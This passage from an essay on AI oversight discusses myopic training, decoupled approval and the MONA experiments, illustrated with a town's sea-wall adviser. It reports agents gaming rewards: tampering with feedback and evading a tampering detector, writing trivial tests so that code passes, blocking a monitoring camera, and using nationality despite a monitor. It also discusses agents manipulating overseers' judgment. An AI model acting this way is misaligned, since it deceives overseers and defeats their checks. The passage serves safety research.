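These cases call for different remedies. A can prove its Sudoku squares are right by showing the full solution, and the adviser can likewise submit all the stages of its plan. There is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message, although there may be a short proof that it does. The overseer therefore needs somebody to look for problems, which is the opponent's job in a debate, but this helps only if the opponent can find the message.

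B could also inspect A's internal computations. This would give B the missing information, but only if B understood how those computations work, which is a hard research problem if A is a large neural network.

A strict overseer might refuse to approve anything it doesn't understand. Christiano replies that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Suppose an arrangement of boulders has protected every harbour where it was built, and nobody knows why. Engineers who insisted on an explanation would reject a good design. But if they approve it on its record, the adviser can also earn approval for designs that only resemble past successes. Amplification may not resolve this, because by the time the assistants can explain the boulders, the adviser may be proposing designs that are even harder to explain.

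### Persuading the overseer within one answer

The overseer's judgment can also go wrong because the agent has influenced it. As Lindner told Filan in 2025, MONA doesn't prevent this, because an agent may still seek high approval by bad means within a single step.

The adviser can mislead engineers without intending to. Suppose it writes thousands of letters during training, and one way of presenting costs happens to make engineers overlook the price of repairs. Letters that present costs this way earn higher marks, so training makes them more common. An engineer who inspected the adviser's reasoning for a plan to deceive would find none, because training selected the misleading presentation without any such plan.

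Richard Ngo, who doubts that myopic training has clear safety benefits, argues that a model can also manipulate an overseer through the overseer's predictions of what the model will do. In his example, developers train a model to write bestselling novels but let it produce only one paragraph at a time, assuming that one paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone. The model plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer must predict the rest of the book, and so encounters the propaganda before the model has written it. The propaganda sways the overseer to rate the first paragraph slightly higher, and training reinforces the planning that produced it.

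The supervisor could try to predict that propaganda was coming without working out its content. Ngo answers that the propaganda may be part of what would make the book sell, so the supervisor has to examine it. He adds that predictions too vague to recreate the propaganda would also be too vague for judging plans that depend on detail. To supervise the building of a rocket, for instance, the supervisor would have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket needed. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that a supervisor could judge the rocket but not recreate the propaganda.

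This argument is weaker for the sea wall than for the novel, because the engineers can assess a plan to raise the wall in three stages without predicting the wording of the adviser's later letters. The argument is stronger for advice that works by persuasion, such as a campaign to move residents inland, because the engineers would have to imagine the campaign to judge it.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

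Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, a method that prevents some actions from improving their own ratings. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose the adviser can either commission a survey, which deserves a mark of 7, or hold a reception for the engineers, which deserves 5. A reception puts the engineers in a good mood, and they then add 4 to any mark they give. Under ordinary approval, the reception gets 9 and the survey 7, so training favours receptions. Under decoupled approval, the engineers may have attended a reception whichever action they are rating. If they have, the survey gets 11 and the reception 9. If they haven't, the survey gets 7 and the reception 5, so the survey leads by 2 in both cases.

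The general proof is short. Let *a* be the action taken, *k* the action rated and *c* the amount that tampering adds to the rating. Training changes the policy π in proportion to the rating times ∇log π(*k*|*s*), the direction that makes *k* more likely. Since *a* and *k* are independent, and *c* depends only on the results of *a*, the expected contribution of tampering is

E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)] = 0.

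The second factor is zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so the pushes toward different actions cancel on average.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, and the agent can falsify the record by moving the blocks. They trained agents with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, and with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

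| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return from the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a fair estimate of accidental disturbance. Approval with γ = 0 removed most of the tampering even without decoupling. Those agents threw the blocks about when they came across them but didn't go looking for them. A penalty for detected tampering worked much worse. The agent learned to escape the detector by moving both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84 percent of episodes. The approval results are averages of only two training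 runs per method, though the runs differed little.

The guarantee requires tampering to raise every rating equally. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the rating only when the overseer is asked about those same actions. A persuasive letter is one example. The engineers have to read it to rate it, so it influences them whether or not the adviser sends it to the town. The propaganda in Ngo's novel reaches the supervisor in the same way. The researchers suspect that decoupling may still help if such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to later work.

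Decoupling also leaves the overseer with less information. If the adviser commissions a survey but the engineers have to rate a reception, they can't use the survey's progress to judge the reception and have to imagine how the reception would have gone. When an action's main effects lie fifty years away, they would have to imagine most of those effects even without decoupling, but with it they also lose early results that might have corrected their judgment.

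## Whether far-sighted approval is the same as a long-term reward

When the engineers mark advice about 2080, they mostly judge effects they expect but have not seen, so an adviser that seeks a high mark benefits from predicting those effects too. In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that this removes much of the reason for short-sighted training. He reasoned that approval good enough to train a capable agent must account for long-term consequences, so the agent benefits from the same long-range planning as an ordinary reinforcement learner and may become dangerous in the same way. Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper by Farquhar and colleagues, accepted the mathematics behind this argument but still thought approval was the safer signal.

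### Turning approval into reward

The mathematics concerns the optimal value function, *Q*∗(*s*, *a*). This is the total discounted reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then making the best possible choices afterwards. Ngo's argument has these premises:

1. The ideal approval for an action is its *Q*∗, which counts everything the action makes possible later.
2. An agent trained at γ = 0 on *Q*∗ makes the same choices as an agent trained with foresight on the true reward.
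3. Every approval function, good or bad, is the *Q*∗ of some reward function.

Short-sighted training can therefore reward any behaviour that far-sighted training can, so setting γ to 0 is no protection by itself.

Suppose the town has two plans and cares about two years. Plan A lays foundations for a higher wall, which is worth nothing this year and 5 points next year. Plan B patches the old wall, which is worth 2 points this year and 1 next year. With γ = 0.9,

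*Q*∗(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

*Q*∗(B) = 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9.

An adviser trained with foresight on the points learns to choose A. If the engineers add up the points over the years themselves and give A a mark of 4.5 and the other option 2.9, an adviser trained at γ = 0 also chooses A, because A has the higher mark.

To go from approval to reward, Ngo takes any approval function *M* and defines

*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′),

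where *s*′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. Next year's best approval is 5 after A and 1 after B. The formula therefore gives 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 for A and 2.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 2 for B, which are the original rewards for this year. It works for any *M* because a far-sighted agent values an action at its reward plus γ times the best value it can reach next. That adds back what the formula subtracted and leaves *M*(*s*, *a*).

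Far-sighted training on this converted reward differs from adding up the engineers' marks, which can reward the adviser for arguing for a friendlier panel. Suppose the adviser includes this argument in a letter recommending A, which lowers this year's mark from 4.5 to 4.4 and raises next year's best mark from 5 to 7. Under the conversion, the letter's reward is 4.4 − 6.3 = −1.9, and the 6.3 gained from next year's mark brings the total back to 4.4. This is less than the 4.5 the letter would earn without the argument, so training discourages the argument, as it would at γ = 0.

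Ngo acknowledges that the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence the training setup. If it can inflate its score at certain steps, far-sighted training rewards it for reaching those steps, while short-sighted training mostly does not. Uesato and colleagues, who include Ngo, designed decoupled approval for agents that can influence their feedback. In 2020, though, Ngo doubted that this difference between far-sighted and short-sighted training would matter much in practice. An agent exploring at random would be very unlikely to find a way to rewrite its training code, so an agent that did rewrite it would probably have intended to. He thought developers should worry about how that intention arose, and did not expect short-sighted training to help much with that.

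### What each kind of error costs

No panel knows *Q*∗ exactly. Suppose the engineers undervalue the foundations and give A a mark of 2.5. The adviser trained on the true reward still chooses A, but the one trained on the engineers' approval chooses B, so the town gets 2.9 instead of 4.5, a loss of 1.6.

Suppose the engineers' marks are right but the reward comes from a faulty flood gauge. Plan C moves the gauge behind a warehouse, where next year it will record perfect protection and produce a reward of 100 points. The town will actually fail to detect a flood and lose 10 points. The engineers don't foresee the false reading, but they see no benefit in moving the gauge and give C a mark of 0, so the adviser trained on approval chooses A. The adviser trained on the gauge values C at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and chooses it. The true value of C is 0.9 × −10 = −9, so the town ends up 13.5 points worse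 off than under A.

| Error | Adviser trained on approval, γ = 0 | Adviser trained on measured reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chooses A | Chooses A |
| Engineers mark A at 2.5 | Chooses B and loses 1.6 | Chooses A |
| Gauge pays 100 after C | Chooses A | Chooses C and loses 13.5 |

Even if the false reading came 29 years after the town moved the gauge, with no reward in between, the second adviser would value C at about 4.7, which is still more than A.

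This comparison makes approval look better than the mathematics alone would justify, because the two errors differ so much in size. If the gauge recorded next year's benefit from A as 3 instead of 5, the far-sighted adviser would value A at 2.7, choose B and lose 1.6, as the other adviser did. If the engineers mistakenly gave C a mark of 90, the short-sighted adviser would choose C.

Approval and reward also have the same worst-case loss. If every approval is within *e* of *Q*∗, the action with the highest approval is at most 2*e* worse than the best action at each step, and these losses add up over time to at most 2*e*/(1 − γ). If every reward is within *e* of the truth, the estimated value of any policy is off by at most *e*/(1 − γ), so choosing the wrong policy also loses at most 2*e*/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, both limits are 20*e*. Any advantage for approval must therefore come from the kinds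 of error that overseers tend to make.

### Shah's case for approval

Shah's main claim is that small errors in specifying a reward can end up rewarding catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to. This claim is about which behaviour training rewards, and he agrees with Ngo that short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted thinking.

His reason is that most simple rewards favour the same dangerous intermediate goals. An agent can earn more of almost any reward if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Approval rewards gaining resources or avoiding shutdown only if the overseer thinks those steps are right. Shah gives the example of an AI that learned to steer a racing boat in circles because this earned points. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

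He concedes that training a far-sighted agent on a person's actual approvals, converted with Ngo's formula, would not reward catastrophe either. He sees no reason to convert them, because approval already identifies which action deserves the credit, and after the conversion the agent has to work that out again. Ngo agrees that the short-sighted agent would learn faster in that case. So both accept that γ = 0 is not what keeps the adviser away from C. It avoids C because its marks come from engineers who see nothing good in moving the gauge.

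A commenter on the exchange raised a related objection, that the equivalence proves too much. If the engineers assigned every mark at random, the formula would still convert those marks into a reward, and the adviser would maximize it perfectly. Yet nobody would expect random marks to produce an adviser that seeks power. The equivalence alone therefore does not show whether the reward is dangerous. Ngo's further argument, that approval has to predict outcomes to be useful, needs a separate answer.

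Shah also believes that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) lends this some support. It concerns systems that learn a reward function from people's choices between two stretches of behaviour. Most such work assumes that people prefer the stretch that earned more reward. The paper argues that if people actually judge by regret, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage, which is an action's *Q*∗ minus the best *Q*∗ available. In the town's case, that is 0 for A and −1.6 for B. Developers who think they have learned a reward may therefore have learned something much closer to approval. Approval would then be natural for people to give, although their errors would be no less harmful.

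### Ngo's berries

Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent gets a point of reward for every berry, it learns that power and resources help it collect more. Suppose the reward is replaced by a supervisor who approves of actions to the extent that they expect more berries to result. If the supervisor predicts correctly, the agent learns to seek the same power and resources. Ngo argued that many approval functions are harmless, but only because they don't teach the agent how to get anything done, and that approval good enough to make the agent competent would also teach it to seek power.

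Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo answered that a supervisor who saw this could also penalize it through a reward.

Ngo and Shah are describing different supervisors. Ngo's supervisor predicts the quantity of berries and approves of whatever increases it, so this approval is the *Q*∗ of the berry reward and has all of that reward's faults. Shah's supervisor judges the whole action, including effects that have nothing to do with berries. Ngo is right that this supervisor could penalize bad behaviour under either approval or a long-term reward, but the two differ when the supervisor notices nothing. If nobody knows about the fault, the gauge still gives a reward of 100, and far-sighted training credits C for it. Under approval, the engineers give C extra marks only if they expect something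 good from it. A long-term reward can therefore favour a harmful plan that nobody understands, while approval gives that plan no advantage.

Training by approval doesn't reward a good plan that nobody understands, which is why Ngo regards approval as a serious handicap. Developers could train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with a simple rule that rewarded winning. To train it by approval, they would have had to understand the advantages of its moves, which he thinks would have delayed the program by years or decades.

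Two others considered when errors in approval would stay small. The commenter TurnTrout argued that approval would produce a dangerous policy only if many nearly independent judgments all favoured it. Ngo replied that the judgments are not independent, because the overseer asks each time whether the action will lead to the desired result. Abram Demski suggested that the term "myopic training" would be useful only if it meant training in which small errors in the signal rarely cause huge errors in outcomes. On this view, training could tolerate random mistakes in separate answers but not a single mistake about human values that spread through many of them. For example, if all the engineers relied on the same faulty model of the seabed, they could approve fifty years of bad decisions without ever disagreeing.

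### Waiting to see what happens

The supervisor could also wait for some results before giving approval. Ngo's example is an agent that sends an email. With short-sighted training, the supervisor has to judge the email at once. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can give the email a reward of 0 and later give a reward based on the reply, and training passes the credit back to the email. Shah said that approval can also use this information, because the supervisor can watch the whole sequence before rating each action separately.

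Ngo called this arrangement semi-myopia and replied that it gives up the protection. Suppose a series of actions leads the supervisor to believe that the final state is wonderful. If the supervisor waits for that state before rating the earlier actions, they will approve of all of them, so training reinforces the whole plan even at γ = 0. Shah agreed that if overseers are worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions, they shouldn't let the agent take that many before they judge it.

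In the sea wall case, the engineers could wait a year, learn what the foundations are worth, and correct their mark for A from 2.5 to 4.5. But waiting would also raise their mark for C from 0 to 90 if they relied on the gauge instead of checking the seafront themselves. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In one of the safest, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be without watching what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole sequence in the real world and calculates approval from the final reward, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

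Waiting hardly helps with advice about 2080, and both Ngo and Shah accept that training on such long plans has to rely on predictions. Ngo also says that his case is weaker for systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories, than for systems that act in the world. The adviser's letters are somewhere between the two, because the town acts on them.

Training in a simulator would make the disagreement matter again. Ngo expects nearly all far-sighted training to take place in simulation, where long sequences can be run quickly. A simulator could run the coast forward to 2080 in an afternoon, and the town could train an adviser on the simulated flood damage. Any fault in the simulation would then have the same effect as the faulty gauge. If the program treated flooded houses as empty land, the adviser could learn to flood houses. Farquhar and colleagues note that simulator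 training has one modest benefit, since it cannot reward a system for exploiting real-world features that the simulator leaves out.

### The remaining disagreement

By the end, Shah thought they mainly disagreed about whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences are. Ngo broadly agreed with that description. He expected the supervisor of a competent agent to predict outcomes and judge them, which amounts to working out a reward and converting it into a value. Shah answered that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For instance, most people don't calculate the outcomes before they reject killing one person to give organs to five others.

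Their disagreement also depends on how capable the overseer is. Shah conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences, but he expected methods such as amplification and debate to keep the overseer more intelligent than the agent. Ngo had also assumed a more intelligent overseer. He said the answer would depend on what happens during amplification, which neither claimed to know.

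Evan Hubinger suggested imitation as a way to train an agent without judging the consequences of its actions, since imitation favors a manipulative answer only if the overseer would have written it too. Ngo thought this was a reasonable exception, but doubted that systems trained this way could compete with others.

The engineers can't judge a new design for the wall by habit alone, because someone has to estimate what the sea will do to it. Ngo's argument is strong on this point, since useful approval of long-range advice has to include predictions. But the engineers don't therefore have to approve of whatever maximizes one predicted quantity. They can predict that C will produce an excellent gauge reading and still reject it because they can see how it would do so.

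### An overseer who foresees only the score

Filan put Ngo's argument to David Lindner in 2025. Lindner granted that a policy of long-term manipulation could be optimal under short-sighted training, but thought training was much less likely to find it. Training changes a model gradually, so each change has to get more approval than similar alternatives. The early steps of a plan to cheat usually look odd, and a slightly lower rating is enough to discourage them, even if the overseer doesn't know their purpose.

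Filan replied with a deliberately far-fetched case in which the local steps do earn approval. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that would leave its overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees giving a high rating, and so gives one now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions. Lindner did not object to the logic but said the question was how often such a coincidence would occur.

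They concluded that the danger is greatest for an overseer with partial knowledge. Engineers who do not foresee the gauge's false reading give C a mark of 0, and those who foresee both the reading and the flood give it −9. But engineers who foresee only the excellent reading give it 90, and short-sighted training then leads to C. Lindner considered such partial knowledge unlikely in a person who thinks a plan through, but agreed that a prediction market could have it. Traders betting on next year's gauge reading would profit by spotting the effect of C, without having to tell the engineers why the reading would be high.

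The programmer in *Non-myopia stories*, who scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract, is in a similar position. A feature that made it almost impossible to close an account would keep the number of users high. If the programmer predicted only that number, they would approve the feature, and the AI would learn to build more like it. They could reject it if they also asked how it kept its users.

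Experiments could measure how much an agent would lose by relying on an overseer's imperfect foresight. Filan suggested training a Go program at γ = 0, using the value function of a program about as good as a strong amateur as the approval signal, and measuring how far the new program surpassed the old one. Go would suit the test because some computer openings look like mistakes until a player follows them about ten moves ahead, and games typically last around 200 moves. Lindner liked the proposal and expected that such a program could become significantly superhuman with a good enough approval signal, because people can recognize good moves that they would never have found.

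## Experiments with short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

Ngo and Shah argued mostly from imagined agents. Five years later, Farquhar and colleagues trained real agents with the MONA method and presented the results at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In each task, they compared MONA, which credits an action only with its own step's score, with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the language-model experiments, they scored both kinds of agent in the same way.

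The researchers wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which getting the high score takes at least two steps. An adviser does this if it argues for a friendlier panel this year and gets better marks next year. Raising a letter's mark by including a flattering chart is a single-step hack. In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues say they assume that people can judge one action more easily than a long sequence, and that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous. They therefore consider it progress if only single-step hacks remain.

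### The two objectives

An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximizes the expected value of

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at the current step and the sum runs to the end of the episode. A MONA agent learns to maximize

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

The first term is the immediate reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and the second is approval, which here covers only the action's later effects. In the town's choice between two plans, the 4.5 for laying foundations is all approval, while the 2.9 for patching the old wall is an immediate reward of 2 plus an approval of 0.9.

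As Ngo's equivalence argument implies, perfect approval makes a perfectly trained MONA agent as good as the best ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues also consider imperfect approval. They prove that if the approval for an action is the reward an expert would collect by taking over afterwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. It does so because at every step it picks the best action given how the expert would continue. An agent that only imitated the expert could not outperform them.

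The theorem that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards rests on a test. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a score that counts for the action. Under MONA, such a chain runs through this year's panel but not next year's.

### Writing tests and then passing them

The first experiment gave an agent some control over how its own work would be judged. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first read a problem description and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that a correct program should return. Then it wrote the program. An adviser would be in a similar position if it drafted the inspection standards for the sea wall in one letter and earned marks for meeting them in the next.

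A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program earned a reward from 0 to 1 based on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. To measure how good the programs really were, the researchers used ten to twenty reliable tests per problem, which they hid from the agent. They trained the agent on 649 problems and set aside 500 for evaluation.

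The score for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose that ten varied tests and ten trivial ones are all correct, so either set earns 0.1, and that the agent's programs pass 60 percent of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, which gives 0.7 for varied tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA training gives the first step 0.1 in both cases, so it doesn't reinforce either choice over the other.

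The researchers trained ten agents with each method. Both kinds began to write better programs after 300 to 400 training steps, but their tests already differed. One problem was to write a program that capitalizes the first and last letters of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

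After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was hacking heavily. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem with Python's built-in sorting function.

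Across the ten runs, the ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward but did worse on the hidden tests. A developer who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the worse agents. During training, the MONA agents also tried strategies that involved hacking, so they did not avoid the hack just because they never came across it.

The result depends on more than the training method. The MONA score did not reward varied tests, so the variety probably came partly from habits the model already had. A model that began with a strong habit of writing trivial tests might have kept it. The researchers had also handicapped the model, which was already good at such problems, by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected how it explored and learned.

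They also tried to choose tasks in which hacking would be easy to observe, but failed with one. In that task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but settled into competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. There was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent, so the auctions provide no evidence for or against it.

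### The camera and the boxes

The language-model episodes had only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated world based on an example by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. An agent moves around a grid, usually four squares by four, and can push two boxes. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can earn a second point by first blocking the camera with a box.

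Pushing in the second box is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, which is always the case because an episode lasts at most 50. Ordinary training therefore favours blocking the camera whenever the agent can.

The researchers produced the approval by first computing the best policy under a reward that gave 1 point for the first box and took away a point for each further box. They then used that policy's value function as the overseer's foresight. They could weaken this foresight by adding random noise and could also vary the planning horizon, which is the number of steps of reward that training took into account. Training with a horizon of one step is MONA, and training with a horizon as long as the episode is ordinary reinforcement learning.

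With perfect foresight and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. Noise made short horizons less effective, since the penalty for a step is only 0.01 and two neighbouring positions may differ in value by little more than that. At one noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.9 (nearly the value of a box), the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with large noise, some horizons gave strong performance without any hacking.

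When the researchers removed approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval. This fits MONA's design, in which approval makes the agent competent and the short horizon keeps it from hacking.

In another version with four boxes, the number the agent needed to block the camera varied from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the longer the training horizon could be without the agent learning to hack. Developers could use this to choose a horizon if they knew how many steps the shortest hack took. They usually won't know, so the researchers advise a conservative estimate.

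An agent might avoid hacking only because it never discovers how. To rule this out, the researchers started MONA training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. It stopped doing so and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch. At least in this small world, changing the incentives was enough to remove the behaviour.

A longer horizon is not always more dangerous or more rewarding. In one decision problem the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes another path and ends with −91. A short-sighted agent could also reach a hack by chance, so the researchers could not prove that MONA excludes any particular class of hacks. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

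### When approval comes from results

In a second language-model task, an ordinary agent used applicants' nationality to decide on loans despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while a MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality. The researchers then kept MONA's one-step training and changed only the source of the approval. After the agent took its first step, a frozen model, which training did not alter, completed the task, and the result served as the approval for that step.

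Multi-step reward hacking returned under this arrangement, which looks safe because the agent can't coordinate with its later self. The agents quickly learned how the frozen model reacts and chose first steps that led it to high-scoring results.

This is the most important result for long-range advice, because the town might be tempted to use the same arrangement. Suppose it builds a computer model of the engineers, lets the model read each letter, and simulates their decisions and the resulting gauge readings. The simulation takes an afternoon, and its result becomes the letter's mark. The mark is present-tense and γ = 0, but an adviser can now earn a higher one by writing letters that lead the simulated engineers to move the gauge behind the warehouse, whether or not anyone thinks moving it is a good idea.

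Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to rest on the overseer's judgment rather than on results. The overseer can still put a great deal of work into that judgment, such as consulting a prediction market or spending thousands of hours researching a single action. The agent can also explain why its action is good, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer within one step.

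Their full ranking has six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer produces approval | What the engineers would do | Effect on the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Ask whether the letter helps a plan that they could carry out | Gains only from steps the engineers could use, which is very restrictive |
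| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Ask whether the letter is a good start, without watching later letters | Gains from any step whose value they can see |
| Delegates the prediction to a stronger predictor | Open a prediction market or hire a research team | May gain from a hack that the predictor foresees but does not report as a problem |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | Carry on from the letter themselves and mark it by the result | Gains by nudging the engineers into completing a hack |
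| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Simulate the adviser's later letters and their results | Has nearly the same incentives as under ordinary training |
| Plays everything out in the real environment and repeats the calculation of ordinary training | Wait for the actual results | Has exactly the same incentives as under ordinary training |

The researchers expect that overseers should often use the second method, which they used in their main experiments. Overseers can usually judge plans they could not have devised, so the first method gives up more than necessary. The frozen-model experiment, in which a frozen model takes the overseer's place, shows the danger of the fourth method. The researchers support the ranking as a whole by argument and leave testing it in a realistic setting to later work. For the same reasons, they argue against training on simulated hindsight, in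 which overseers rate an action after seeing a simulated outcome.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

In most of the gridworld experiments, the overseer's foresight came from a policy that already solved the task. Real overseers have no such policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, replaced it with an overseer that learned from examples. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

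| Agent | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | About a million |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 99.9% | 0.0% | About a million |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 11.9% | 0.0% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team had released, so they quantify the original result but do not independently replicate it. Only the last row is new. Its agent avoided the hack, but it also failed to push in any boxes about 88 percent of the time.

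Heath attributes this mainly to the short training and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to block the camera. Most configurations were run only once, and Heath discloses that AI agents did some of the coding and experiments. The pilot therefore can't show that learned approval is safe, but it does show that a hacking rate can be misleading when reported without a success rate.

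### The cost of ignoring outcomes

MONA agents will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, because their training doesn't maximize total reward. This was an advantage in the test-writing experiment, where much of the ordinary agents' extra reward came from hacking. It is a disadvantage when the reward is right and the overseer fails to see why an action is good.

Farquhar and colleagues say that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. AlphaGo played it in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer asked to approve it beforehand would probably have given it a low rating.

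The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a strange move that wins must be good. But a strange plan for the coast may produce excellent readings only because it has made the gauge inaccurate. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using short-sighted training with far-sighted approval for the AI systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They designed the method for much more capable systems, whose plans people might not be able to evaluate.

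This disadvantage is smaller for advice about 2080, because the town has no outcomes from 2080 to train on anyway. Under MONA, it also can't use early results, such as the wall's condition after five winters, to reward the letters that led to them. But the engineers could still learn from those results and mark later letters more wisely.

In the comments on the researchers' post, one reader asked whether an agent trained this way would just learn actions that looked good but accomplished nothing. A reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve of clicking on the menu, but would then approve of going back and clicking on the booking link, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The reply also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action to prevent such mistakes.

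This works for restaurant bookings because a wrong page appears within a second. But if the engineers approve a wall because of a mistaken idea about the seabed, they will next see a well-built wall. Nothing will prompt them to go back, and every later letter may build on the error.

The town would also struggle to find out whether the method had worked. Farquhar and colleagues could tell that their MONA agents were better, despite lower measured scores, because they had held back reliable tests. The town would have no such test for its adviser until 2080. If a MONA adviser scored worse than an ordinary one, the town would have to judge from the theory, or from results on shorter tasks, whether it was less competent or only more honest.

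### What remains possible in a single step

The programming task also allowed a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. The agent could write a program that recognized each of its tests and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Some agents did this, and only the penalty for long programs made it not worthwhile.

How much this matters depends on the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be as large as overseers can judge accurately, but safely below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. The training procedure treats an adviser's letter as one step, even if it contains a plan for fifty years of construction, so a misleading argument anywhere in it is a single-step hack, and the theorem doesn't apply. The town could ask for one stage of the plan at a time, but the engineers would then have to judge the first stage without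 knowing the rest, which is the difficulty that *Informed oversight* describes.

The method also does not determine what goals an agent acquires. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about its own goals during a task and chooses an action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Training does not reward this choice, but it might still favour agents inclined to make it if those agents were also better at the task. The researchers call this a reasonable concern that their experiments do not settle.

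## Scoring a long-range forecast before the outcome is known

The town can grade the forecaster this week by comparing the forecaster's probability with the engineers' own, but the grade is only as reliable as the engineers' estimate. Researchers have also proposed scoring forecasts against rival panels, later forecasts or the laws of probability, but a forecaster can score well on any of these and still be wrong about the sea.

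### Panels that predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between the person's prediction and that median. The organizers can pay it as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about 2080.

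Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of overtopping is 30 percent and expects the other panel's median to be 10 percent. If the median is 10 percent, her penalty is (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 for reporting her honest estimate and zero for reporting 0.1. Uncertainty about the median adds the same amount to both expected penalties, so 0.1 is still her best report, and reporting honestly still raises her expected penalty by 0.04.

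This temptation is weaker if she thinks the other panel is good, because she may then take the 10 percent she expects from it as a reason to doubt her own 30 percent. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes accuracy as a possible Schelling point, meaning an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to give.

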